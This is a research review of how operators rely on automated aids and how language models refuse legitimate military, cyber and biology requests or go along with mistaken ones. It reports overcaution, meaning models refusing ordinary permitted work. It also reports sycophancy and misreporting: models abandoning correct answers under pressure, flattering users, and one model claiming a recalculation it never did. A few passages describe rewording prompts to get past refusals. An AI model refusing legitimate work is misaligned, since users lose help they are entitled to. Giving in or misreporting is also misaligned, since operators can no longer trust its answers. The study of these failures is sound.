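Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the finding in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, along with a second experiment. The two experiments had 40 participants in total. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. On this evidence, complacency is a problem of divided attention. Staff officers rarely have only one thing to watch, so the single-task result offers little reassurance about them.

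### Whether the finding carries over to refusals

The word "constant" here refers only to the automation's rate of failure. In both groups, the malfunctions came at unpredictable intervals, and nothing told participants which ones the automation would miss. The experiment therefore compares a fixed rate of unpredictable failures with a shifting one. It does not test the argument that operators benefit from knowing which requests a model will refuse.

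Variation helped because it kept people looking for failures that were otherwise easy to overlook. Tan et al. distinguish automation that fails noisily from automation whose reliability drops without any signal, so that operators have to infer the drop from sparse clues. The missed malfunctions were silent, since the green light stayed on. A refusal is noisy, so the officer who asks for a blast radius and is refused will notice without being vigilant, and the main benefit of variation disappears.

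Erratic refusals could help by keeping operators wary in general, so that they check the model's answers and catch more of its over-compliance. The spread of distrust that Dixon and colleagues found makes this a little more plausible. But the participants in the simulation saw variation in the same function they had to check. Variation in whether a model answers is weak evidence of whether its answers are right. The participants could also see each fault on a gauge, whereas an officer whose mistaken belief the model has confirmed may have nothing to look at.

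Variation in the quality of answers is a closer match. An officer who has seen a model accept a false premise one day and correct one the next might well check its answers more carefully than an officer whose model has seemed consistently good for months. That would be an advantage of inconsistency, but only if the officer finds out about the error.

People may also perform worse after taking work back from an aid. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one of the tasks automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. They repeated the cycle four times, and six other people worked without automation for comparison. Performance after the return to manual control did not differ significantly from performance before the automation. With only six people for each automated task, the experiment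 could easily have missed a modest drop in performance. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a foreseeable refusal does little harm, because these people took a task back at regular intervals, with no half-finished request and no deadline running out.

Only experiments in which an aid's failures follow a rule can show whether people can learn where it fails. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, attribute many real failures of automation to systematic causes, and they designed a study of 60 command-and-control teams with this in mind. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, players benefited from working out such a rule. This finding is compatible with the complacency results, because a steady failure rate may still make people complacent if they can't tell which cases an aid will handle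 badly.

### An aid that answers "friend" or "unknown"

The closest older equivalent of a model that doesn't answer is a device for preventing soldiers from shooting their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence research project on such devices. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend without a working transponder. The device cannot identify enemies, so its two answers are in effect "friend" and "unknown".

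How a soldier should treat an "unknown" response depends on how often the device recognises friends. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are friends, half are enemies, and the device never identifies an enemy as a friend. If it recognises 80% of friends, one "unknown" in six is a friend. If it recognises 95%, only one in 21 is. A soldier who doesn't know the device's recognition rate can't judge the risk of shooting a friend.

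Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, who ran the experiments on trust in the device, therefore asked whether telling people its reliability would help. They calculated each participant's response bias, or general readiness to shoot, from how often the participant correctly shot an enemy and how often they wrongly shot a friend. They then compared this with the best possible bias, given the proportion of enemies and the payoffs for each decision, to see whether the participant relied on the device too much or too little. Earlier measures had not clearly defined what counted as too much or too little reliance.

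Participants found it difficult to judge the device's reliability from experience. Those who thought it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but how reliable they thought it was did not correlate closely with how much they relied on it. Once told the true reliability, participants trusted the device and relied on it appropriately.

The way the device presented this information also mattered. In a later experiment from the project, participants were better at telling enemies from friends when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when a single display showed both its reliability and its identification of the target. Another experiment varied how soldiers activated the device and what form its feedback took. Those changes affected trust but generally not reliance, so a designer who used only a trust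 questionnaire could have misjudged their effect on reliance.

Bryant also describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists judged whether each figure in a simulated village was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they became marginally more likely to mistake friends or neutrals for enemies, but not significantly better at spotting real enemies. When an aid gives no identification, people have to rely on their expectations, which may be wrong in a predictable direction.

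Telling people about a fault does not always make up for it. When researchers delayed a display of friendly positions by ten seconds, the display became far less useful to people playing infantry soldiers, whether or not they knew about the delay. More recently, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust. The feedback did not improve how accurately they used the automation or add to the benefits of making the automation more transparent. Giving people a usable fact about the aid seems to work better than prompting them to adjust their trust.

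A developer could apply this to refusals by publishing how often a model refuses questions on each subject. An officer who knew that the model refused 40% of questions about munitions could keep the range tables open. But the rate would only help the officer plan. A soldier who knows how reliable the device is can treat "unknown" as evidence about the target and act on it, whereas a refusal carries no such evidence. A single rate also describes the device's reliability fairly well, but may not describe a model whose refusals depend on small changes of wording.

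### Recommendations in targeting decisions

Alarms and identification devices leave the operator to choose what to do. Other aids recommend a choice, which makes automation bias a danger. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied this bias in the design of controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, the operator must quickly decide which missile to send, and one strike could involve as many as 128 missiles.

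Cummings and Guerlain broke the task into steps to see where a computer should help. Rejecting missiles that have too little fuel or the wrong warhead is laborious and follows fixed rules, so they gave that step to the computer. But when choosing the best of the remaining missiles, the operator may have information that the computer lacks, such as that an intelligence agency expects another target soon or that a missile's communications are failing. If the computer goes straight to a recommendation, the operator may skip the steps where they would use that information.

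To find out whether a recommendation would help, the designers tested 64 engineering undergraduates on paper mock-ups of the display. One version showed only the data, and the other also highlighted suggested solutions. The students trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz on the symbols. Six others failed the quiz and did not take part. The designers then measured how quickly and correctly each student made decisions in two trials. More automation did not necessarily improve performance, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias, so the designers kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

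Two paper trials are weak evidence for a decision about a weapon, but other work supports the same conclusion. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. It leads people to overlook problems the aid hasn't flagged and to follow wrong advice. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This doesn't contradict the success of disclosure in the combat identification experiments, because disclosure gives people a reliability figure they can use to decide how much weight to give the aid, instead of telling them to be careful and leaving them to guess when care is needed.

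### From alarms to language models

Automation bias also affects experts, which partly answers the complaint that these experiments used students. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise finds that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. But expertise could still change the size of an effect. An experienced officer may know from memory roughly what a blast radius should be, and so be hindered less by a refusal and catch more false agreement than a student would.

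The sessions were also short. Dixon and colleagues' main trials total 40 minutes, and the varying automation in Parasuraman and colleagues' study had to keep people alert for only two hours. These results don't show whether the alertness would last through a six-month deployment, or whether an officer would have adapted to a model's refusals by then. Most participants faced no penalty worse than a lost bonus or a red screen. Bryant acknowledges that the Canadian project's simulator, adapted from a commercial shooting game, lacked realism and the context of a real operation.

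The aids also gave simpler signals than a language model does. Each signal reported a fault, labelled a target or highlighted an option, and the experimenter could score it as right or wrong. A language model's reply can be partly right, or can be accurate but leave out a crucial fact. Participants could usually check a signal by glancing at the gauge. Checking a paragraph about weapon effects takes longer, and an officer who could do it quickly might not have needed the model.

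Above all, none of these aids could hold a conversation. A student could not rephrase a question to a silent alarm, so the experiments did not test rephrasing, the workaround an officer is likely to try first after a refusal. The Tomahawk display could lead people towards a wrong choice, but neither it nor the alarm could detect which choice a person already favoured and recommend it. This literature therefore covers almost nothing about sycophancy. The older experiments can show how people treat an aid that is often wrong or often silent, but they do not measure what happens when an aid's errors follow the operator's own.

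## Tests of how often and how consistently AI models refuse legitimate requests

Researchers can measure refusals without involving operators. They send a model a fixed list of requests, classify the replies, and then try other models, other wordings or the same request again. The counts provide measured refusal rates, which the theory section had to assume, and repeated requests show how much a refusal depends on chance. These tests can't show what an operator would do after a refusal.

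### Soldiers' questions

The military test by FitzGerald and colleagues is the closest to the officer's situation. US Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put these to 31 public models and sorted the replies into answers, refusals, deflections, blanks and abstentions (labelled "lacks info").

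Answer rates ranged from 66.7% for DeepSeek R1 to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, so even the most forthcoming model left a third of the questions unanswered. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank | Lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
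| Gemma 3 27B | 48.4 | 48.9 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Models with similar answer rates can fail in different ways. Gemma 3 27B and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answered nearly half the questions, but about one in eight of Claude's replies was blank. MiniMax M2 deflected more than twice as many questions as it answered. The true deflection rates may be higher, because the scoring program looked for typical refusal phrases first and would have counted a vague reply without them as an answer. Wrong replies would also have counted as answers, since the scoring didn't check accuracy.

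Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied directly, but only 16.6% when it first reasoned step by step. The gap was smaller on 1,500 variations of the veterans' questions written by other models (72.5% against 42.7%), and it almost vanished on a separate set of 1,047 machine-written questions. Reasoning doesn't always raise refusals, since DeepSeek R1 also reasons before it answers. But an officer who turned on Grok's reasoning for a harder question could easily lose an answer the faster setting would have given.

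The study has two important limits. It was written by employees of EdgeRunner AI, which sells military language models and so benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. The veterans also chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the answer rates apply to a soldier's most sensitive questions, not to everyday ones. However, the study also reported a poor result for one of the company's own military models. It answered only 3.0% of the questions, the same share as the public model it was built on, so training on military material had not reduced refusals. The researchers later raised that model's answer rate to 69.5%, but its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2%.

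A second military benchmark shows how much refusal rates depend on the questions asked. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, and GPT-5 Mini refused none, although it had refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. Johns and colleagues had reviewed their questions by hand to keep out violent content, and a request to pick the lawful option from a list of three is much less alarming than a question about how a weapon works. A staff officer's real questions presumably fall somewhere between the two sets, but neither study shows where. The few questions that models refused included some about when soldiers may fire, and Johns and colleagues suspect that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered the models' safety training.

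### Defenders in a cyber competition

Better evidence on everyday requests comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made while under attack. All were legitimate, and nobody had selected them because they were likely to be refused. The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

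Overall, the models refused 12.2% of requests, from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The paper's count includes vague replies with no usable detail, although Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals. The rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs, so a team that tested them only on logs would not have seen the refusals on other tasks.

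AI models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The researchers call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests that students happened to make, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. A statistical model given only whether a request contained such words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. Refusals therefore seem to depend on how closely a request as a whole resembles harmful ones, and single words matter because they increase that resemblance.

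The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of those without. When a request contained both a claim of authorisation and a security keyword, the rate was 50%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often make false claims of authority, so models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick. Removing the claims lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the raw comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But the team describes rewriting prompts that models had refused, and some of those might have got an answer on a second try without any changes. The team also reports that students who described an attack already in progress had slightly more success, as long as they used no alarming words and didn't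 claim to be authorised.

Context also seems to have little effect on whether newer models refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested attack requests in settings such as healthcare and power grids, where, in the paper's view, a model should always refuse. Refusals depended almost entirely on the request, not the setting. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would help other people and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku is a small model, so a larger one might do better. Still, an officer who asks for a blast radius and explains that it is for protecting troops can't count on the explanation to prevent a refusal.

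### Nineteen models and the same biology prompts

A high refusal rate could mean that a model is indiscriminately cautious or that the test contained many requests worth refusing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by keeping the task the same and changing the risk. Its 141 prompts covered 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The benign version concerned an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a protein from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls, where the same work could serve research or cause harm. In May 2026, the researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

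Overall refusal rates on these identical prompts ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The benign prompts are the best measure of over-refusal, and there the range was nearly as wide:

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Dual-use minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
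| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 66.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

The last column shows how well each model distinguished risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 did best, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, while Llama 3.3 refused almost nothing, even among 15 further requests that any careful model should have refused. A buyer who compared only overall refusal rates would learn little about whether a model refuses the right requests.

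Each vendor's refusals also followed their own pattern. On benign prompts, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Across all risk levels, GPT-5.5 refused requests to write analysis scripts most often, at 97%. DeepSeek R1 rarely refused, and the prompts it did refuse tended to be ones that Anthropic's models answered. Knowing one vendor's pattern may therefore be little help in predicting another's. These differences also make switching to another vendor's model a more promising workaround, since it may well answer what the first refused.

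What users learn about a model's refusals can also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them benign. No prompt changed in the other direction. The refusal rate on benign prompts more than doubled, while the rate on dual-use prompts was already 100% and couldn't improve. The work on backward compatibility warned about this kind of update.

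Weidener and colleagues attribute these rates to Anthropic's whole service, not necessarily to its models, because 99.8% of its refusals cited safety policy and many came from a filter. A vendor could presumably tighten a filter as easily as remove it, and no new model release would alert operators to the change.

To test the effect of the deployer's instructions, the researchers tried four alternative system-prompt setups on 36 of the prompts and five of the models. These included no system prompt, a statement that the user was a credentialed researcher, and an order to refuse when in doubt. Refusal rates for Anthropic's two models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, all of it on benign prompts. Rates for the three models from other vendors varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of the order to refuse. A headquarters that writes its own instructions may therefore greatly change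 how often one vendor's models refuse while barely affecting another's.

### Asking the same question again

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the same questions every time. Models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, and a number called the seed determines which random choices the program makes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested small open models on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of four temperatures and five seeds. A second model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

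For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. This figure counts a prompt as inconsistent even if 19 of the 20 replies agreed. Only 14.3% of prompts had fewer than 16 replies in agreement. With a different model as judge, the 32% fell to 27.3%, and the average for all four models was 24.9%. Treating partial answers as refusals lowered that average to 11.4%, so much of the variation was between refusing and answering partially. Mixed labels were more common at higher temperatures, which make replies more random. They affected between 5% and 12% of prompts at the lowest temperature, depending on the model, and between 13% and 24% at the highest. Some of this variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies.

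Models were least consistent where the rules were unclear. About 89% of the requests involving copyright were unstable by the stricter measure, compared with none of those about self-harm. A soldier's question about munitions could be similarly unclear to a model, because it is legitimate but close to something forbidden. But Larsen tested requests that a model ought to refuse, and used much smaller models than an officer probably would.

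The closest evidence on large commercial models and legitimate requests comes from the screening stage of Jordan's August 2026 study. It gave six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7,664 prompts, mostly from collections of harmless requests that look unsafe. When a model refused a prompt that wasn't in the harmful group, the study gave it the same prompt four more times in fresh conversations. This happened for about 4,500 combinations of model and prompt. The study went on to use 399 of these (about 9%), in which the four new replies included both a refusal and something else. GPT-5.6 accounted for 9 of the 399 and Haiku 4.5 for 144.

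These figures suggest that most refusals by the larger models are repeatable, but they miss two kinds of inconsistency. A prompt that a model refused once and then answered four times would not count as mixed. The screening also didn't repeat prompts that a model answered the first time, so it would miss occasional refusals of questions the model normally answers, which are probably the refusals that would surprise an operator most.

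RefusalBench offers some indirect evidence that refusals are consistent. It matched 703 runs of Opus 4.5 with runs of Opus 4.6 on the same prompts, and the two versions disagreed in only six pairs. They would be very unlikely to agree so often if either refused at random. Many of the prompts were dangerous enough that both versions always refused them, but each version refused about a third of the benign prompts, and the two still disagreed on those in at most six pairs.

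An officer using a large commercial model will probably gain little by resending a refused question unchanged. The main difficulty is that nobody has told the officer the rule, so the refusal may feel random. Changing what the question asks for can help much more. Jordan took 265 borderline requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time. However, a general explanation of blast effects is of little use to an officer who needs a safe distance in metres.

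Small additions to a prompt can also cause a refusal for no obvious reason. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a request to list commonly abused over-the-counter supplements, which a model answered in all five tries. When the researchers added an instruction to reply in JSON, a format that software can read, the model refused once in five tries. An instruction to assume the worst about the request produced no refusals, although a model asked to forecast the results had predicted that it would have the largest effect. One refusal in five could be chance. But an aid built on a language model may add formatting instructions that its operators never see, and if these cause refusals, the operators will not be able to explain them from experience with how questions are worded.

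### Partial answers instead of refusals

Developers have tried to reduce over-refusal by changing how models handle doubtful requests. Earlier safety training mostly taught models to comply or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's method for training GPT-5, which bases rewards on the reply instead. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and gains reward for being helpful, either directly or by pointing to a safe alternative, so it can do well by answering the safe part of a question. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe.

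Outside tests found little sign that partial answers had replaced flat refusals on military or biological questions. In FitzGerald and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 refused between 94.7% and 97.3% of the veterans' questions. Partial answers would have counted as answers or deflections. On RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, GPT-5.5 gave partial answers 6.8% of the time and refused directly 87.2% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the same prompts. OpenAI's comparison may well be accurate for the prompts it used, but it doesn't seem to extend to the subjects an officer is most likely to need help with.

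More partial answers would not always be better for operators. If a model withheld a blast radius but told an officer which range table to consult, the officer would lose only a few seconds. A reply that left out one factor but still gave a figure could do more harm than a refusal. Operators need to know that something is missing and why, but partial answers often don't explain this. Weidener and colleagues examined 540 partial answers to dual-use prompts, from nine models that tended to answer partially, and found that only 32.4% gave a safety-related reason.

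### Special access for vetted users

Another approach is to find out who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says defenders should have wide access that grows with trust, validation and safeguards. According to OpenAI, its filters refuse approved users less often when they analyse malicious software, look for vulnerabilities or check that a repair works. The filters still block activities such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. Since June 2026, individual members have needed stronger account security to use the most permissive models. That month, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that approved security companies could also build this access into their products and services, which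 would extend it to their customers.

Approved accounts address the problem that students had in the cyber competition. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the claim is weak evidence, and the 2024 models apparently treated it as a bad sign. An approved account is much harder to fake. It also gives the service information that isn't in the request, unlike the system prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests. Improper requests are presumably rarer among approved users, so the developer can loosen restrictions for them with less risk.

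Defenders are also approved in advance, so they lose no time to the process during an attack. But even with vetted access, it is still hard to tell similar requests apart. OpenAI's filters still block "persistence", the methods an intruder uses to keep access to a system. A defender who has found an intruder needs to understand those methods to remove them, and Campbell and colleagues use this kind of question as an example of a legitimate request that looks like an attack. A tester could measure how much the programme helps by sending the competition's 2,390 requests through both an ordinary account and an approved one, then comparing the refusals task by task.

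## Tests of how often AI models go along with a mistaken or unlawful request

Unlike a refusal, over-compliance has no typical phrases that a program can search for. Testers therefore need cases where they already know the user is wrong or the instruction is unlawful. They then count how often the model fails to object.

### Pushing back on a model's answer

Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a model a question, objecting to its answer and asking again. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one such test, cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. That percentage is hard to interpret, because a model that changes its answer may be giving in or correcting a mistake. Some models also change their answers when the question is repeated without an objection.

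*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of a user's reply from the changes a model would make if it were simply asked again. The study gave 11 commercial models a short conversation containing a question, the model's own answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A control version left out the user's line. If a model changed 30% of its answers after an objection and 10% without one, the effect of the objection would be 20 percentage points. The study ran about 760,000 of these conversations.

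One set of questions consisted of 240 short moral dilemmas, which show whether a model shifts but not whether it was right. Some user lines stated the opposite opinion, while others only questioned the answer. These are the effects on four of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
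| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How far a model gave way to an opinion was almost unrelated to how far it gave way to a challenge. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A headquarters that tested GPT-5 Mini by asking "are you sure?" would have found it fairly steady, but that test would not have shown how the model responds to an opinion, such as an officer's remark that a figure must already include a safety margin.

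Asking for a yes or no brought the two rankings closer together but introduced a bias towards "no". In 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, pressure made the model more likely to answer "no" however the question was worded, while it favoured "yes" in only 9. An officer who asked whether a distance was safe, and then whether it was dangerous, might get "no" to both questions.

In Huang and Zhang's data, models gave way most on questions where their own repeated answers were divided. The effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on these questions than on questions the models always answered the same way. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that most fully trained models abandon firm and loose answers about equally often when the user names an alternative. Yao and colleagues used open models and multiple-choice questions, which may explain the difference. In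 Huang and Zhang's most affected models, questions that were always answered the same way still accounted for about half of the total effect, because most of the questions were of that kind.

Six models had to track two counters over several rounds and say whether one ended above a threshold. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or giving in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than correct ones, by 51 points after a stated opinion and 65 after a mild challenge, and it did this by redoing the arithmetic. Without pushback, 15% of its replies showed new working. Under four of the six polite lines of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and at least 84% of those replies reached a result on the correct side of the threshold.

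Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones after a stated opinion, by 16.5 points. Of its replies without visible working, 98% changed the answer. One of these said it had recalculated, but showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. A simple count of changed answers would class both models as sycophantic, although an officer would want the first model to keep giving up wrong answers more readily than correct ones.

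So an operator who questions a figure should look for a new calculation in the reply, and distrust a reply that only claims to have checked. But a calculation does not prove that the figure is right. When the researchers planted a calculation containing one error, Sonnet 4.6 defended the wrong result more often than it did without a calculation. The researchers also ran nine of the 11 models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so an officer who turned reasoning on might find that the models give in less often than these figures suggest.

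### Requests built on a false premise

A user can also put the mistake into the request itself, as the officer would by asking for an order that leaves the troops in place. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The requests treated the two names as different drugs, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The team had earlier shown that all five models could match such names almost perfectly, so a failure to object can't be explained by the model not knowing the names.

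GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most, but still only 21. These models are old, so the rates probably don't apply to current ones. The difference between knowing that a request is wrong and objecting to it is still important, because a buyer who tested only a model's knowledge would have missed the problem.

The researchers then told the models in the prompt that they could reject a request, which raised rejections to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4. Adding a second hint, a reminder to recall the relevant facts, raised both to 47, all with the correct reason. With both hints, Llama 3 8B rejected 33 requests without giving the correct reason, which would leave a user no better informed about the drugs.

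Hints like these are easy to add, and a headquarters could put the permission to object in its standing instructions. The reminder is harder to generalise because, as Chen and colleagues point out, somebody would have to foresee the factual error in each mistaken request, and the officer who needs correcting is least able to do this.

Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear rejections, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set. GPT-4o mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100, and Llama's from 30 to 99. The improvement carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so the models had learned more than a list of drugs.

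### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company finished releasing on Friday, April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

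The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This real-world case supports the view that users' ratings can make a model more agreeable, although OpenAI published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

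OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the user trial and released the update. User trials are a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people tend to like being agreed with. A headquarters that chose a model by asking its staff which one they preferred could make the same mistake.

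OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI gave no advance notice of the update because it expected the change to be subtle. For operators, the lack of notice may matter as much as the sycophancy, because an officer who had learned over months when the model would disagree would have had no reason to doubt that knowledge on April 25.

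### Whether newer models agree less

The evidence on newer models is mixed, even among models from the same company. In Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas, Claude Opus 5 didn't give way even on questions where its own answers were divided. Compared with the older Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way far more to a stated opinion but far less to a mild challenge.

A Stanford University study found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Губайловский writes in the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that agreeing with the user was one of three weaknesses that grew worse.

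Two other recent studies found that models gave up plain facts. In TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), a researcher at the University of Cincinnati describes models that reject an absurd claim at first but give in after a few more turns. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since that study. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London found that models quickly abandoned established climate science. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that all 15 models in that experiment gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection.

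The UNESCO report doesn't break down this experiment's results by model, so a buyer can't use it to choose between models. Illingworth therefore ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about the climate and three kinds of pressure. Only ChatGPT gave way, when Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. The test was very small, but a staff officer might also mention rank or expertise to a model.

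### Requests that break the law of war

Models refuse much more often when a request is openly unlawful. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts that violate international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a conflict may fight. The prompts covered 161 customary rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply was a refusal and whether it gave a reason. The researchers then repeated the test with a standard safety system prompt that listed forbidden and required conduct and told the model to mention the law where relevant.

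| Model | Refused | Refused with an explanation | Refused with an explanation, safety prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0% | 24.5% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 99.1% | 7.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 56.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 35.4% | 58.7% |
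| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 70.5% | 93.2% |

All the percentages are shares of the 322 prompts. The safety prompt must also have made Mistral Large refuse more often, since its explained refusals alone then outnumbered all its refusals before the safety prompt was added.

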